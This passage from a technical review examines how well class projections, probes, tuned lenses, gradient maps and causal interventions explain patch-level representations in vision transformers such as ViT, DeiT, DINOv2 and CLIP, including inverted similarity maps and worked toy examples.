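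Others had noticed the inversion earlier. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) described CLIP's similarity maps as erroneous and contrary to human understanding. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to self-attention. In the last layer, the highest-scoring token on the map attends mostly to regions whose content differs from its own. They attribute this to the lack of any training signal for individual patches.

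Their remedy changes how the map is computed but not the trained weights. It adds a parallel path through the later layers, in which each token attends mainly to tokens with similar value vectors. The path skips the MLP layers, which Li and colleagues found to push the [CLS] token away from the text of the correct class. The overlap between maps and objects improved by 22 to 36 points on average, depending on the network.

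Li and colleagues also found that the map for a class looks a lot like the map for an empty text, so much of what it shows has nothing to do with the class. They connect this similarity to scattered bright spots rather than to the inversion, and remove it by subtracting features that all classes share. It could also contribute to the inversion. If the background scores higher for any text, the zebra map reveals little about where CLIP represents the zebra. Computing A after subtracting the empty-text map would show how much of the inversion is specific to the class, but Schaffer and colleagues don't report this.

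In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) compute the similarity between every image token and every text token, then train a small convolutional network to turn this larger map into one matching score. This score outperforms CLIP's usual one on many benchmarks. The object doesn't have to be the brighter part of the map, since the network can learn whether the map is inverted.

Schaffer and colleagues question whether the inversion needs fixing. CLIP's training never required an image token to resemble the text describing its patch, so an inverted map doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. This seems right for CLIP's own task, but someone who wants to locate objects with CLIP still needs a repaired map.

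Training can also impose the alignment. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, work with models that answer questions about an image in words. They find that maps made with the language model's vocabulary matrix often work badly in models newer than LLaVA, such as Qwen2.5-VL. Their explanation is that attention moves image information into the text tokens. They add a term to the loss that raises the probability of "cat" for image tokens inside the cat's bounding box and lowers it for those outside:

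$$L = -\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} \log p(v \mid s) \; - \; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \notin P'} \log\left(1 - p(v \mid s)\right)$$

Here P is the set of all image tokens, P′ is the set of tokens in the box, and v is the word. After fine-tuning with this term, the maps follow the objects closely, as expected, because the term rewards exactly what the maps display. Measures of hallucination also improved, which suggests that the locally readable information was useful to the model.

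### Different maps from the same training data

Public checkpoints differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so Schaffer and colleagues also trained several hundred small ViTs on artificial images. Each image is 20 × 20 pixels of random noise, with an 8 × 8 object at a random position. For the classifiers, the object's pixels come from one of 10 or 20 random distributions, one per class. For the contrastive models, the object comes with a matching vector in place of a caption. All the networks in the main experiment have 12 layers, and the researchers trained each configuration with three random seeds.

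The most influential setting was the ratio between the variation in the object and the variation in the background noise. The typical outcomes were:

| Object's variation compared with the background's | Classifiers | Contrastive models |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower | aligned | inverted |
| About equal | unexplainable | aligned |
| Much higher | inverted | inverted |

The type of training doesn't determine whether a map comes out inverted, since classifiers can be inverted and contrastive models can be aligned. Poor performance can't explain it either, because models trained on the same task performed similarly, and almost all the classifiers were close to 100% accurate when the ratio was far from one. The same pattern appeared with 6-layer contrastive models, and with classifiers on a harder dataset in which the classes also differ in how their pixels vary together.

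Whether a map comes out aligned or inverted can depend on the random seed alone. In one contrastive configuration, three seeds produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model, although the models differed only in their random initialization and in the samples drawn from the same data distribution. Some classifiers, such as DINOv2-L/14, produce aligned maps for one group of classes and inverted maps for another.

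Each public model in the comparison is usually a single training run, so the inversion of DeiT-S could come from its training recipe or its random seed. Retraining DeiT-S a few times would help settle which. We can't predict the answer from the artificial images, because a photograph's background, unlike independent noise, often contains evidence about the class.

### One prediction, three maps

The first section introduced a toy transformer in which a constant α changes the maps but not the predictions. A small example shows how. Suppose an image has three patches, and their evidence for the class "zebra" is 8, 1 and 1. Evidence here is proportional to how much likelier the patch's content is if it shows a zebra than if it shows background. The zebra is in the first patch, but the classifier doesn't know the position in advance, so the best it can do is to add up the evidence from all the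 patches. The optimal logit is the logarithm of the sum, log 10. (Each class also has a constant, which is zero here.)

The toy computes this in four steps:

1. Each image token starts with its own evidence in a coordinate reserved for zebras. The [CLS] token starts with zero.
2. Attention weights are equal for all tokens, and the value matrix multiplies by a constant proportional to α. The attention layer therefore adds 10α to the zebra coordinate of every token.
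3. The [CLS] token now holds 10α. An image token with evidence e holds e + 10α, because the residual connection keeps its original content.
4. The head divides by α and takes the logarithm.

The [CLS] logit is log(10α/α) = log 10 for every permitted α. An image token's logit is log(10 + e/α), which does depend on α:

| α | [CLS] token | Zebra patch | Each background patch | Zebra minus background |
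|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 10 | log 18 | log 11 | 0.49 |
| −1 | log 10 | log 2 | log 9 | −1.50 |
| 100 | log 10 | log 10.08 | log 10.01 | 0.007 |
| −100 | log 10 | log 9.92 | log 9.99 | −0.007 |

The zebra patch scores higher with α = 1, lower with α = −1, and almost the same with α = 100. This agrees with the general formula in Schaffer and colleagues' proof, which has the total evidence in place of the 10. Values of α between −1 and 0 are excluded because the logarithm may not exist. For example, with α = −0.5, the zebra patch would need the logarithm of 10 − 16 = −6.

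The theorem concerns averages over images. In a single image, a background patch can contain more evidence than the object by chance, in which case the map for α = 1 highlights the wrong patch.

The toy model stores class information in different coordinates without using extra capacity to convert it back, which seemed necessary earlier. Its value matrix flips the sign of the evidence before it reaches [CLS], and the head's weights already account for the flip. The [CLS] token receives only what attention delivers, so it gets the right answer. An image token also contains its own original evidence, and applying the head to that evidence gives the wrong sign.

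This suggests mapping what each patch contributes to the [CLS] token through attention, using the split by attention head and position from the previous section. The equivalent in the toy model is to pass each patch's original evidence through the value matrix before applying the classification head. The two signs then cancel, and the zebra wins for every α. If an inverted classifier works like the toy model, this map should come out the right way round. This may also partly explain why Li and colleagues' repair works, since their method builds its maps largely from attention values.

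### How much the toy model proves

The logarithm in the head is not essential, and real classification heads are linear. Without the logarithm, the scores are 18 and 11 for α = 1, and 2 and 9 for α = −1. The predicted class is still optimal, but the probabilities are no longer exact. Any nonzero α is then allowed.

Other simplifications matter more. The toy needs one coordinate per class plus one extra, which would be 1,001 for ImageNet, but ViT-B has only 768. It also has a single attention block and decodes image tokens that don't affect the loss. Schaffer and colleagues respond to this last point by showing that every [CLS] model they tested stays in the same group in the last layer, where the image tokens don't affect the loss either. This shows that real networks have clear patterns there too, but it doesn't show that the toy's mechanism produces them. They chose the toy's weights by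 hand, and the theorem doesn't show that training would find them.

The theorem also doesn't match the measurements. In the theorem, a map is unexplainable when the difference between object and background shrinks towards zero, but A measures only which of the two is higher. With a linear head, changing α from 1 to 100 makes every difference a hundred times smaller but reverses none of them, so A stays the same. A model that is unexplainable under the theorem could therefore have an A of 98%. In DINOv2-L/14, by contrast, whether the object or the background is higher changes from image to image. The toy therefore explains how equally good classifiers can have aligned or inverted maps, but it doesn't explain the unexplainable models in the measurements.

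For a particular checkpoint, it's best to measure A before drawing conclusions from its maps, which the released code does for any ViT from timm, DINOv2 or OpenCLIP. A few hundred outlined images are usually enough. With 200, the standard error of A is at most 3.5 percentage points, small compared with the gap between 98% and 2%. Models like DINOv2-L/14 make it worth computing A separately for broad groups of classes. It also helps to report the size of the difference relative to the spread of scores within an image. Repeating the measurement with a randomly chosen wrong class shows whether the map is specific to the label. If a zebra stands out just as much for "teapot" as for "zebra", the map may show where the object is, but not where the network represents a zebra.

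## Choosing between the projection, a trained probe and a gradient map

On an inverted map, the image tokens contain class information, but the final head gives it the wrong sign. A classifier trained on those tokens would learn the right sign. The projection is therefore not always the best tool. The main alternatives are linear probes, the tuned lens and gradient maps.

The first two are close relatives of the projection. For a state x after block b, and leaving out normalization, the class scores are

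$$\text{projection: } E x \qquad \text{tuned lens: } E(A_b x + c_b) \qquad \text{linear probe: } W_b x + w_b$$

The projection needs no training. The tuned lens keeps the head E but first applies a correction learned for each block, made up of a matrix $A_b$ and a vector $c_b$. A linear probe replaces the head with a new learned matrix. A gradient map estimates how the class score would change if [CLS] attended more to a given patch.

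| Tool | What it tests | What it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | whether a state already matches the class prototypes | one forward pass | misses class information in other coordinates, or reads it with the wrong sign |
| Linear probe | whether any linear direction separates the classes | labelled training images and a fit for every block | finds information that the network ignores |
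| Tuned lens | whether a corrected state predicts the final output | unlabelled training images and a fit for every block | skips ahead to the final answer |
| Gradient map | which patches would raise the class score with more attention | a forward and a backward pass per image and class | holds only for small changes |

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled hidden states. If it accurately classifies hidden states from new images, some linear combination of the state's entries separates the classes. The first section described a network that stores class information in rotated coordinates. A probe would succeed on that network, where the projection gives only noise.

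But we can learn little from a probe's success about whether or how the network uses the information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple scenes and asked whether a particular object, such as a blue sphere, was present. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states behind the one-word answer. At the best layer, the probes recovered the colours, materials and number of the other objects almost perfectly, although the answer did not depend on any of these.

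Scores from a model's own head pass on less information, but some of it is still irrelevant. In the same study, probes could recover much of this irrelevant information from the tuned-lens scores of just two words, "yes" and "no", across the layers. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that the projection can also miss information the model relies on later, because that information may never appear as a top-ranked output.

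Probes also need a lot of data. A probe that maps a ViT-B state to 1,000 classes has 768,000 weights to learn. Training the same probe with shuffled labels, or on a network with random weights, shows how much of its accuracy comes from the probe itself.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects two faults of the plain projection. It comes from work on language models, but linear probes on image classifiers partly inspired it, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024).

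The first is a constant bias. Applying the head early leaves out the remaining layers' contribution, which is not zero on average, so the projection favours some outputs whatever the input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured this bias in the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing the average projected distribution with the average final one. They differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. The vector $c_b$ removes this bias, and the matrix $A_b$ corrects for representational drift.

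Training starts with $A_b$ as the identity matrix, so the lens begins close to the plain projection. It then adjusts both parameters to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output. The published recipe uses 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens, about 65.5 million tokens in total. Training uses no labels, so if a ViT mistakes an impala for an ibex, the lens's target is also "ibex". Training therefore does not encourage the lens to learn class information that the model lacks.

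In language models, the tuned lens's correction matrix is also much smaller than a probe, because it has d × d weights, while a probe has a row of d weights for each of 50,000 or more vocabulary entries. The difference is small in a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, where the correction matrix has 589,824 weights and a probe has 768,000. On CIFAR-100, the probe is smaller, with 76,800 weights. If the 100 prototypes are linearly independent and we ignore normalization, the tuned lens can then reproduce any linear probe exactly, so the two methods differ only in their training target.

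Image tokens lack that target, because a [CLS] classifier makes no final prediction for them. Training the lens to match the [CLS] prediction on these tokens would reward it for predicting "zebra" from grass and sky. A probe trained with the image's label on every token has the same problem. The lens and the probe are therefore safer for following [CLS] through the blocks than for locating an object.

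The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a tuned lens's learned correction can hide intermediate steps and produce something that merely resembles the final output. Suppose an early [CLS] state encodes only that a photograph is mostly green. A tuned lens could learn that the network often classifies green photographs as "frog" and output "frog" long before the network has detected a frog.

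*LatentLens* (2026) compared the tuned lens with the plain projection on image tokens, though only inside language models. It tested four combinations of a language model and an image encoder, and used another language model to judge whether the decoded words were interpretable. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 points in one combination and lowered it by 0.8 to 9.1 points in the other three. In the combination with the largest loss, it helped in early layers but reduced the share by 31 to 44 points in late ones. An ImageNet classifier might behave differently, but these results are a reason to compare any tuned lens with the plain projection before relying on it.

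For [CLS], correcting only the bias takes less compute because it requires no optimization. $A_b$ stays the identity matrix, and $c_b$ is the average difference between the final [CLS] state and the one after block b, over a few thousand unlabelled images.

### The gradient map of the 2023 paper

Vilas and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each image token would help to build a class representation in [CLS]. The procedure is:

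1. Choose a class c and a block b, and project the [CLS] state after that block onto the class prototypes.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the chosen class, $\ell^b = -\log p_c$.
3. Differentiate the loss with respect to $a_t$, the attention weight from [CLS] to image token t in one head of that block, and reverse the sign. A positive value means that more attention to this token would lower the loss.
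4. Plot the values for that head and block as a heatmap, or sum them over all heads and blocks for a global map.

A formula shows what the gradient measures. Let $o_t$ be what the head would add to [CLS] per unit of attention to token t. If we ignore the block's MLP and normalization, then

$$-\frac{\partial \ell^b}{\partial a_t} = \Big(e_c - \sum_k p_k e_k\Big)\cdot o_t$$

The bracketed term is the prototype of the chosen class minus the average of all prototypes, weighted by the classes' current probabilities. A patch therefore scores high if it supports the chosen class more than the other classes that currently have high probability.

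In the small network with classes cat (2, 0), dog (1, 1), car (0, 2) and boat (−1, 1), suppose the [CLS] state is (0.5, 1). The probabilities are then 45.5% for car, 27.6% for dog, 16.7% for cat and 10.2% for boat. One patch would add (1, 0) per unit of attention and another would add (0, 1). Both vectors have a dog logit of 1, so the projection gives them the same dog score. The gradient for "dog" is 0.49 for the first patch and −0.29 for the second. The second is negative because that patch raises the car logit by 2, and car is the most probable class. The first patch raises the cat logit by 2, but cat is less probable, so the effect on the gradient is smaller.

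This has a useful side effect. Adding the same vector to every prototype doesn't change the bracket, so these maps need no centring.

Unfortunately, the bracket also shrinks towards zero as the probability of the chosen class approaches 1. If the probability of "dog" computed from [CLS] is already 99% after block 11, almost all the gradients in that block will be tiny. Blocks where the probability is still spread across several classes then dominate the sum, even if a later block contributes more to the final logit.

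The gradient is not multiplied by the attention weight, so a patch that gets little attention from [CLS] can still score high. The map shows where more attention would favour the chosen class, which may not be where [CLS] attends. Vilas and colleagues suggest comparing the map with the attention weights to find useful patches that the network underuses. Since any class can be chosen in the first step, maps for "impala" and "ibex" can also show which parts of a misclassified photograph favour each class.

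*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method. It projects the average of all tokens at each layer instead of [CLS] alone, and differentiates the class score instead of the loss. It then sets negative gradients to zero and averages over heads, tokens and layers. Using the score keeps the gradient from fading at high confidence, but loses the comparison with competing classes.

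Gradient maps may work where patch score maps are inverted. On a CLIP-type ViT-B/16, LeGrad's maps classified 77.5% of pixels correctly as object or background. This model appears from its description to be the same checkpoint in which Schaffer and colleagues found that the object outscored the background in only 2.2% of images. However, the image sets differ, and Schaffer and colleagues leave gradient methods to future work, so nobody has compared the two kinds of map on the inverted ImageNet classifiers.

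The Jacobian lens lies between the projection and a gradient map. It replaces a class prototype with the average derivative of the final score with respect to the intermediate state, so it accounts for what later layers typically do with that state. *MicroLens* describes a version for language models, estimated once on web text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) instead averages over 23 images and compares two words, such as "dog" and "grass", at each image token of a vision-language model.

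In the toy transformer from the previous section, the derivative of the [CLS] score with respect to a patch's original evidence is positive for every permitted α, so this lens would not produce an inverted map. In a [CLS] classifier, it would also correctly give zero for image tokens after the last block. However, the lens averages over images, so the effects of a direction that raises the score in some images and lowers it in others can cancel out.

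### Deletion tests

A heatmap can look convincing without showing which patches the network relies on. Deletion tests check whether it does by removing patches in the heatmap's order of importance and measuring accuracy along the way. The result is summarized by the area under the accuracy curve, which is the average accuracy over the whole range of removal. If accuracy stays at 80% until half the patches are gone and then falls steadily to zero, the area is 60%.

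Vilas and colleagues ran the test in both directions on ViT-B/32. They compared their global map with an established method that passes relevance scores backwards through the network (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, 2021).

| Test | Removed first | Better result | Vilas and colleagues | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | least important patches | higher | 83.63% | 84.54% |
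| Positive | most important patches | lower | 41.28% | 39.29% |

The older method does slightly better in both tests. Vilas and colleagues describe the results as similar, which is fair, although they give no margin of error for the differences. Their method adds a separate map for each block and head, but the deletion tests use only the sum of these maps, so they don't evaluate the separate maps.

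Vilas and colleagues could remove up to 60% of the least important tokens, about 29 of 49, without reducing accuracy, and accuracy sometimes improved. But the ViT-B/16 that Shi and colleagues tested also lost no accuracy when they masked more than half of its patches in an order that didn't depend on any class, so the comparison with random removal is better evidence. The gradient map's area was significantly higher than random in the negative test and significantly lower in the positive test.

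Part of the improvement may also come from the class used to compute the importance scores. Both areas in the negative test are above 81.71%, the accuracy of the intact ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-S. If the scores use the correct class, removing the "least important" patches can remove evidence for a wrong answer and so correct a mistake. Bousselham and colleagues tested both options on their CLIP-type ViT-B/16, and LeGrad's area in the negative test was 50.24% with the predicted class and 52.27% with the correct one.

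Deleting patches also creates inputs unlike those in training. Vilas and colleagues remove tokens, which a ViT can handle because attention works with any number of them, but a network trained on 49 image tokens may behave oddly with 10. Bousselham and colleagues instead cover parts of the image, which keeps the number of tokens the same but adds artificial patches. In a positive test, accuracy can fall because the evidence is gone or because the input is unusual, and the curve doesn't show which.

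Random removal controls for the number of missing patches but not their arrangement. An importance map tends to leave a connected region, while random removal leaves scattered fragments. Removing a connected region of the same size from a random place would be a stricter control. Another option is to fine-tune the network first on images with randomly missing patches, so that gaps are no longer unusual, but the test would then apply to a slightly different network.

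Doing well in a deletion test doesn't guarantee a good outline of the object either. Bousselham and colleagues report these results for the CLIP-type ViT-B/16, using the correct class in the deletion tests:

| Method | Negative test (higher is better) | Positive test (lower is better) | Overlap with outlines | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheferCAM | 49.28% | 17.70% | 47.47% | 21 |
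| TextSpan | 52.81% | 14.26% | 40.26% | 3.8 |
| LeGrad | 52.27% | 13.97% | 58.66% | 96 |

CheferCAM, a later and simpler method by Chefer and colleagues, weights the attention maps by their gradients. TextSpan adds up how well the features in intermediate layers match the text for a class, without using gradients. TextSpan nearly ties with LeGrad in the deletion tests, but its maps overlap much less with the objects. A network can rely on the background, so a map that outlines the object neatly is not necessarily more faithful.

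The number of layers summed also matters. In the negative test, LeGrad worked best on ViT-B/16 with only some of the layers, while larger models benefited from more. Summing over every block, as Vilas and colleagues do, may therefore not be best for a network as small as ViT-B/32.

### The comparison with 10-shot probes

Vilas and colleagues also used deletion tests to compare their framework with linear probes. They trained a separate probe for each of the 50 token positions in each of the 12 blocks of ViT-B/32, 600 probes in total, using ten images per class. They then sorted each image's tokens by how highly the probes ranked the correct class, and removed the tokens in that order.

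In some inner layers, the probes generally identified the class more accurately than the projection did. But the probes' scores didn't significantly predict which patches mattered for the network's decision. Vilas and colleagues conclude that probes can pick up features the network doesn't use, whereas the projection measures alignment with the network's own prototypes.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two methods compared in the deletion test differ in more than the classifier. The probe scores measured how readable the class was in each token, while the 2023 framework's results came from the gradient map. A gradient with respect to attention estimates a patch's effect on [CLS] much more directly than any readability score does. The projection's identifiability scores might have failed the test too.

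The small training set is another possible cause. Each probe had 9,190 training images for about 700,000 weights, so its scores were probably noisy. Training on more images would reduce the noise, but might also help the probe find more information that the network doesn't use. It's hard to predict which effect would be larger.

Using a separate probe for each position also makes scores harder to compare across positions. A probe for a corner patch learns mostly from backgrounds and one for a central patch mostly from objects, so a difference between two tokens' scores may come from their probes. The projection avoids this problem because it applies the same matrix everywhere. A single probe shared by all positions in a layer would avoid it too.

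A fairer experiment would rank the patches by identifiability and by the gradient of the loss, for both the projection and the probe, and repeat this with probes trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 images per class. If the projection still ranked patches better than well-trained probes when both used the same kind of score, that would show a general advantage. The 2023 result shows only that scores from these 10-shot probes are a poor guide to patch importance.

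The projection's computational advantage is more certain. It needs one forward pass over the images of interest, while probes also need a pass over the training images and hundreds of fits. But this extra work is modest by current standards, and all the hidden states for the 10-shot probes would take up only about 17 GB. The extra work alone is therefore rarely a good reason to avoid probes on a network of this size.

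### Pictures instead of class names

A class projection can't show properties that ImageNet has no class for, such as "striped" or "wet". Probes could, but someone would have to list the properties and label images for each one. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) avoids the list by turning internal states into pictures. The paper studies ViT-bigG/14, a 48-block CLIP encoder in the image generator Kandinsky 2.2, whose diffusion model can draw a picture from the encoder's output.

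The simplest version, Diffusion Lens, normalizes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and passes it to the diffusion model. The pictures begin to resemble the input photograph from around layer 30. But when the method is applied to the output of a single attention head, the pictures are often largely unrelated to the photograph.

Their Diffusion Steering Lens isolates what one head contributes directly:

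1. Run the encoder on the photograph and on random noise, and store the head's output in each case, x and x*.
2. In the noise run, replace the head's output with x* + α(x − x*), where α is 100.
3. Keep the outputs of all later heads and MLPs as they were in the noise run, so that they can't react to the change.
4. Draw a picture from the encoder's final output.

This is the visual counterpart of direct logit attribution. Takatsuki and colleagues found that small values of α gave noisy pictures, while values above 10 gave stable ones. With α = 100, the head's contribution should dominate the residual stream, and the final normalization then removes most of the information about its original size, so a head that adds very little could still produce a vivid picture.

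Takatsuki and colleagues checked the pictures with two ablation experiments. In the first, they removed the output of one head at a time and measured how far the encoder's output moved. Heads whose pictures resembled the photograph tended to have larger effects, and this relationship was weaker for Diffusion Lens. Some heads with matching pictures had little effect. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensate for the missing head, but the loss of size information could also explain these small effects.

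The second experiment used ImageNet photographs with an object, such as a flower, pasted onto them. A vision-language model classified each head's picture by whether its main subject was clearly a flower. Removing the selected heads, from the last layer to the first, moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph. This worked about as well as choosing heads by directly measuring their effect on the output, and consistently better than removing the same number of random heads per layer.

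The study chose its random heads only from those whose pictures did not show the flower, so this baseline is easier to beat than a random choice among all heads. It also used only eight ImageNet photographs. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amplification may change what a state represents, and that the diffusion model can add details that the state doesn't contain. The method requires a diffusion model trained to generate images from the encoder's output, so it can't yet be applied to the ImageNet classifiers of the 2023 study.

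## Testing whether the model uses what the projection shows

No experiment is needed to show that the high identifiability of image tokens in the last block cannot affect a [CLS] classifier's prediction, because the classifier discards those tokens after that block. Skipping their updates in the last block would leave every logit unchanged. The last-block image-token rates that Vilas and colleagues report for [CLS] classifiers therefore describe a by-product of the computation.

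### The route from an image token to the prediction

In earlier blocks, an image token can affect the prediction, but only through the attention layers of later blocks. For image token t, one attention head adds this to the [CLS] token:

$$a_t \, W_O W_V \, x_t$$

Here x_t is the token's normalized state, a_t is the attention weight from [CLS] to the token, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. If no later layer changes the result, and ignoring the final normalization, the logit of class c rises by

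$$a_t \; e_c \cdot (W_O W_V \, x_t)$$

Class projection computes e_c · x_t without the two matrices. The scores agree only if the matrices leave the class direction roughly unchanged.

Suppose the class prototype is (1, 0), the attention weight is 1, and the two matrices together swap the coordinates of whatever passes through them:

| Image token | Projected score | What attention adds to [CLS] | Change in the class logit |
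|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The token that matches the prototype perfectly adds nothing to the class, while the token with a score of zero adds 1. Alignment is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for causal use, where "causal use" means that changing the information in a state changes the model's prediction. Schaffer and colleagues' toy transformer, with its equal logits and opposite maps, is a more elaborate example of this.

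Real heads don't swap coordinates this neatly, but they do discard much of each token. In ViT-B, each head reduces a token's 768 numbers to 64 before writing to [CLS], so at least 704 independent directions in the token have no effect on what that head writes. A class component could lie mostly in those directions. Together, the 12 heads of a layer can cover all 768 directions, but each head has its own attention weights.

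A token can also affect the prediction without adding anything to the class logit. If [CLS] divides its attention equally between a token that would add 2 to the zebra logit and one that would add 0, the logit rises by 1. Without the second token, all the attention goes to the first and the logit rises by 2. Even when a class component reaches [CLS] and ranks first in the projection, later layers can overwrite it, as *PatchLens* points out for language models.

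Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, found a component with a weak projection but a large effect. They studied BEiT, a ViT that fills in masked patches by choosing from a fixed codebook of visual tokens, so the codebook vectors take the place of class prototypes. Their 10,000 test images show dart shapes with the notch masked. BEiT usually fills the notch, which turns the dart into a triangle.

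The early attention heads show almost no preference for either completion when projected onto the codebook, though one head in the first layer pushes weakly but consistently towards the triangle. Arnold and Gröbner tried multipliers from −2 to 2 on several candidate heads. When they scaled the first-layer head's output down to 30%, BEiT's probabilities shifted towards keeping the notch. Most of this head's influence must therefore pass through later layers, and a direct projection leaves that part out. The head is special only to the extent that scaling other early heads the same way would change the result less.

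### Shuffling [CLS] tokens between images

*Lab Note*, the January 2026 blog post, tests whether a network uses the class information in its early [CLS] tokens. The source is informal, but the experiment is easy to repeat. The author ran batches of 128 ImageNet images through a network, randomly shuffled the [CLS] tokens within each batch at one layer, and let the network finish. Each image then continued with its own image tokens and, almost always, another image's [CLS] token. Fewer than 1% of images would get a [CLS] token from an image of the right class.

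The five models were Google's ViT-B/16, a distilled DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. In all of them, linear probes predicted the label from [CLS] with accuracy that rose gradually from layer to layer. Yet shuffling hardly reduced the networks' accuracy until the last layers.

Some of these models don't classify from [CLS] alone. DeiT averages the predictions from [CLS] and a second "distillation" token, and DINOv2's classifier also uses the mean of the image tokens. The author repeated the experiment with these extra inputs switched off. Shuffling in the last layer then reduced accuracy to chance in every model except CLIP, so the shuffling does remove the label information. The CLIP classifier in this experiment averages the image tokens and doesn't use [CLS], which explains why shuffling had little effect on it at any layer.

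The network may use the early label information in [CLS] and still recover when that information is wrong, so the post's conclusion that the network never uses it is too strong. A follow-up post by the same author, *lab notes* (2026), tests for this recovery in Google's ViT-B/16 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The author again shuffled [CLS] at one layer, then applied linear probes trained on unshuffled images to [CLS] at every layer.

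At the shuffled layer, probe accuracy dropped almost to chance. In the earliest and latest layers, it was nearly normal again just one layer after the shuffling. In the middle layers, the damage lasted longer, which suggests that [CLS] accumulates some label information there from one layer to the next. The author now concludes that the network uses the information in [CLS], but that the image tokens hold the same information and can restore it.

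Other results support this explanation. Ghiasi and colleagues' ViT still classified most images correctly when [CLS] was added only for the last layer. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that linear probes of a CLIP ViT-L/14 find less class information in [CLS] than in ordinary image tokens in the middle layers, and more only in the final layers.

The shuffling results may not contradict those of Chatzoudis and colleagues, who trace much of the final [CLS] representation to features from early layers. Shuffling removes only what differs between images, so anything that all [CLS] tokens have in common at a layer remains. These common features could account for a large share of the final vector without helping to distinguish one class from another.

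The follow-up post also replaced the [CLS] tokens entering each of DINOv2's last four layers with random tokens drawn from a learned distribution, then trained a small network to predict the class from the result. In the earlier of these layers, the random tokens gave clearly better accuracy than the model's own [CLS] tokens, so the image tokens there evidently contain class information that has not yet reached [CLS]. The comparison somewhat favours the random tokens because their distribution was also trained, and the author calls the results preliminary.

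### Swapping tokens in a network that counts

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang compare what they can read from a token with what happens when they replace it. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count between one and ten black objects on an empty background. Each object is either a square that fills one patch or a rectangle that fills three. The dataset has 1,000 images, 100 for each count, and the network reached 100% accuracy on the training and test images.

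Huang and Chang used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the network into another. (The term is unrelated to image patches.) Their main example uses an image of a square and a rectangle, and the same image without the rectangle. They copied states between the two runs, one layer at a time, and measured the logit for "two" minus the logit for "one".

| State copied | From | Into | Prediction | Layers where this happens |
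|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | two objects | one object | 1 → 2 | early |
| Empty patches in the rectangle's place | one object | two objects | 2 → 1 | early |
| Square | two objects | one object | 1 → 2 | middle |
| Square | one object | two objects | 2 → 1 | middle |
| [CLS] | either image | the other | changes to match the source | final |

The first two rows are unsurprising. Tokens in early layers mostly describe their own patch, so copying the rectangle's tokens is like drawing the rectangle into the image. The next two rows are much stranger, because swapping the square's single token changes the count even though both images contain the same square in the same place. By the middle layers, this token must contain information about the rest of the image.

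Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from one object token, one background token or [CLS]:

| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object token | weakly decodable, but changes the prediction | over 90% decodable, but does not change the prediction |
| [CLS] | over 90% decodable, but does not change the prediction | changes the prediction |

Tests on 20 image pairs with different counts gave the same general pattern. The larger counts also show that the information in the middle layers is imprecise. In one case, the source image had a rectangle and two squares, and the target had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's state in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) raised the prediction from one to two, but never to the source's count of three. With a source image of four objects, copying the states of the rectangle and one square raised the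 prediction to three in layers 6 and 7. The prediction fell to two in layer 8 and to one from layer 9 on.

The probes may miss some information in the middle layers. Each had about 750 training tokens for 7,680 weights, and a linear probe cannot decode a count stored nonlinearly. But the [CLS] probes had just as little data and still passed 90%, so the count is at least harder to decode from object tokens than from [CLS].

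The architecture guarantees that image tokens have no effect after the last block, so layers 9 and 10 are the informative ones. Huang and Chang suggest that the answer in [CLS] is fixed by then and attention no longer carries the count into that token. Another possibility is that every image token now holds the count, so replacing one of the 49 changes little. Swapping all 49 at once while keeping [CLS] would help distinguish these explanations.

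The study shows that decodability and causal use can peak at different depths in the same token, so a curve of identifiability scores can't locate the layer where a network relies on a token. It doesn't show how often class projection misleads on ImageNet, because it used one network on very simple images and measured decodability with trained probes instead of the classification head.

### A test for a class reading

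Suppose the projection shows "zebra" in the image tokens after block 8 of a ViT-B/16. The following test checks whether the network uses this component:

1. State the expected result before running anything, including the block, the tokens, the class and the measure. For example, "removing the zebra component from all image tokens after block 8 lowers the final zebra logit more than a random change of the same size". Choose the block on one set of images and test it on another.
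2. Remove the component along the class prototype, or swap whole token states between images. Removal tests the direction that the projection displays. Swapping tests everything in the token.
3. Repeat the intervention with random directions and with the prototypes of other classes, moving each token by the same distance as before.
4. Measure the final logit of the class, relative to the mean logit, and the accuracy. Compare them with the unmodified run image by image.

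The two interventions in step 2 can give opposite results. In the coordinate-swap example, removing the prototype component from (1, 0) changes nothing, and (0, 1) has no such component to remove. But replacing the token (0, 1) with zeros lowers the class logit by 1, so the network does use that token, through a direction other than the one the projection measures.

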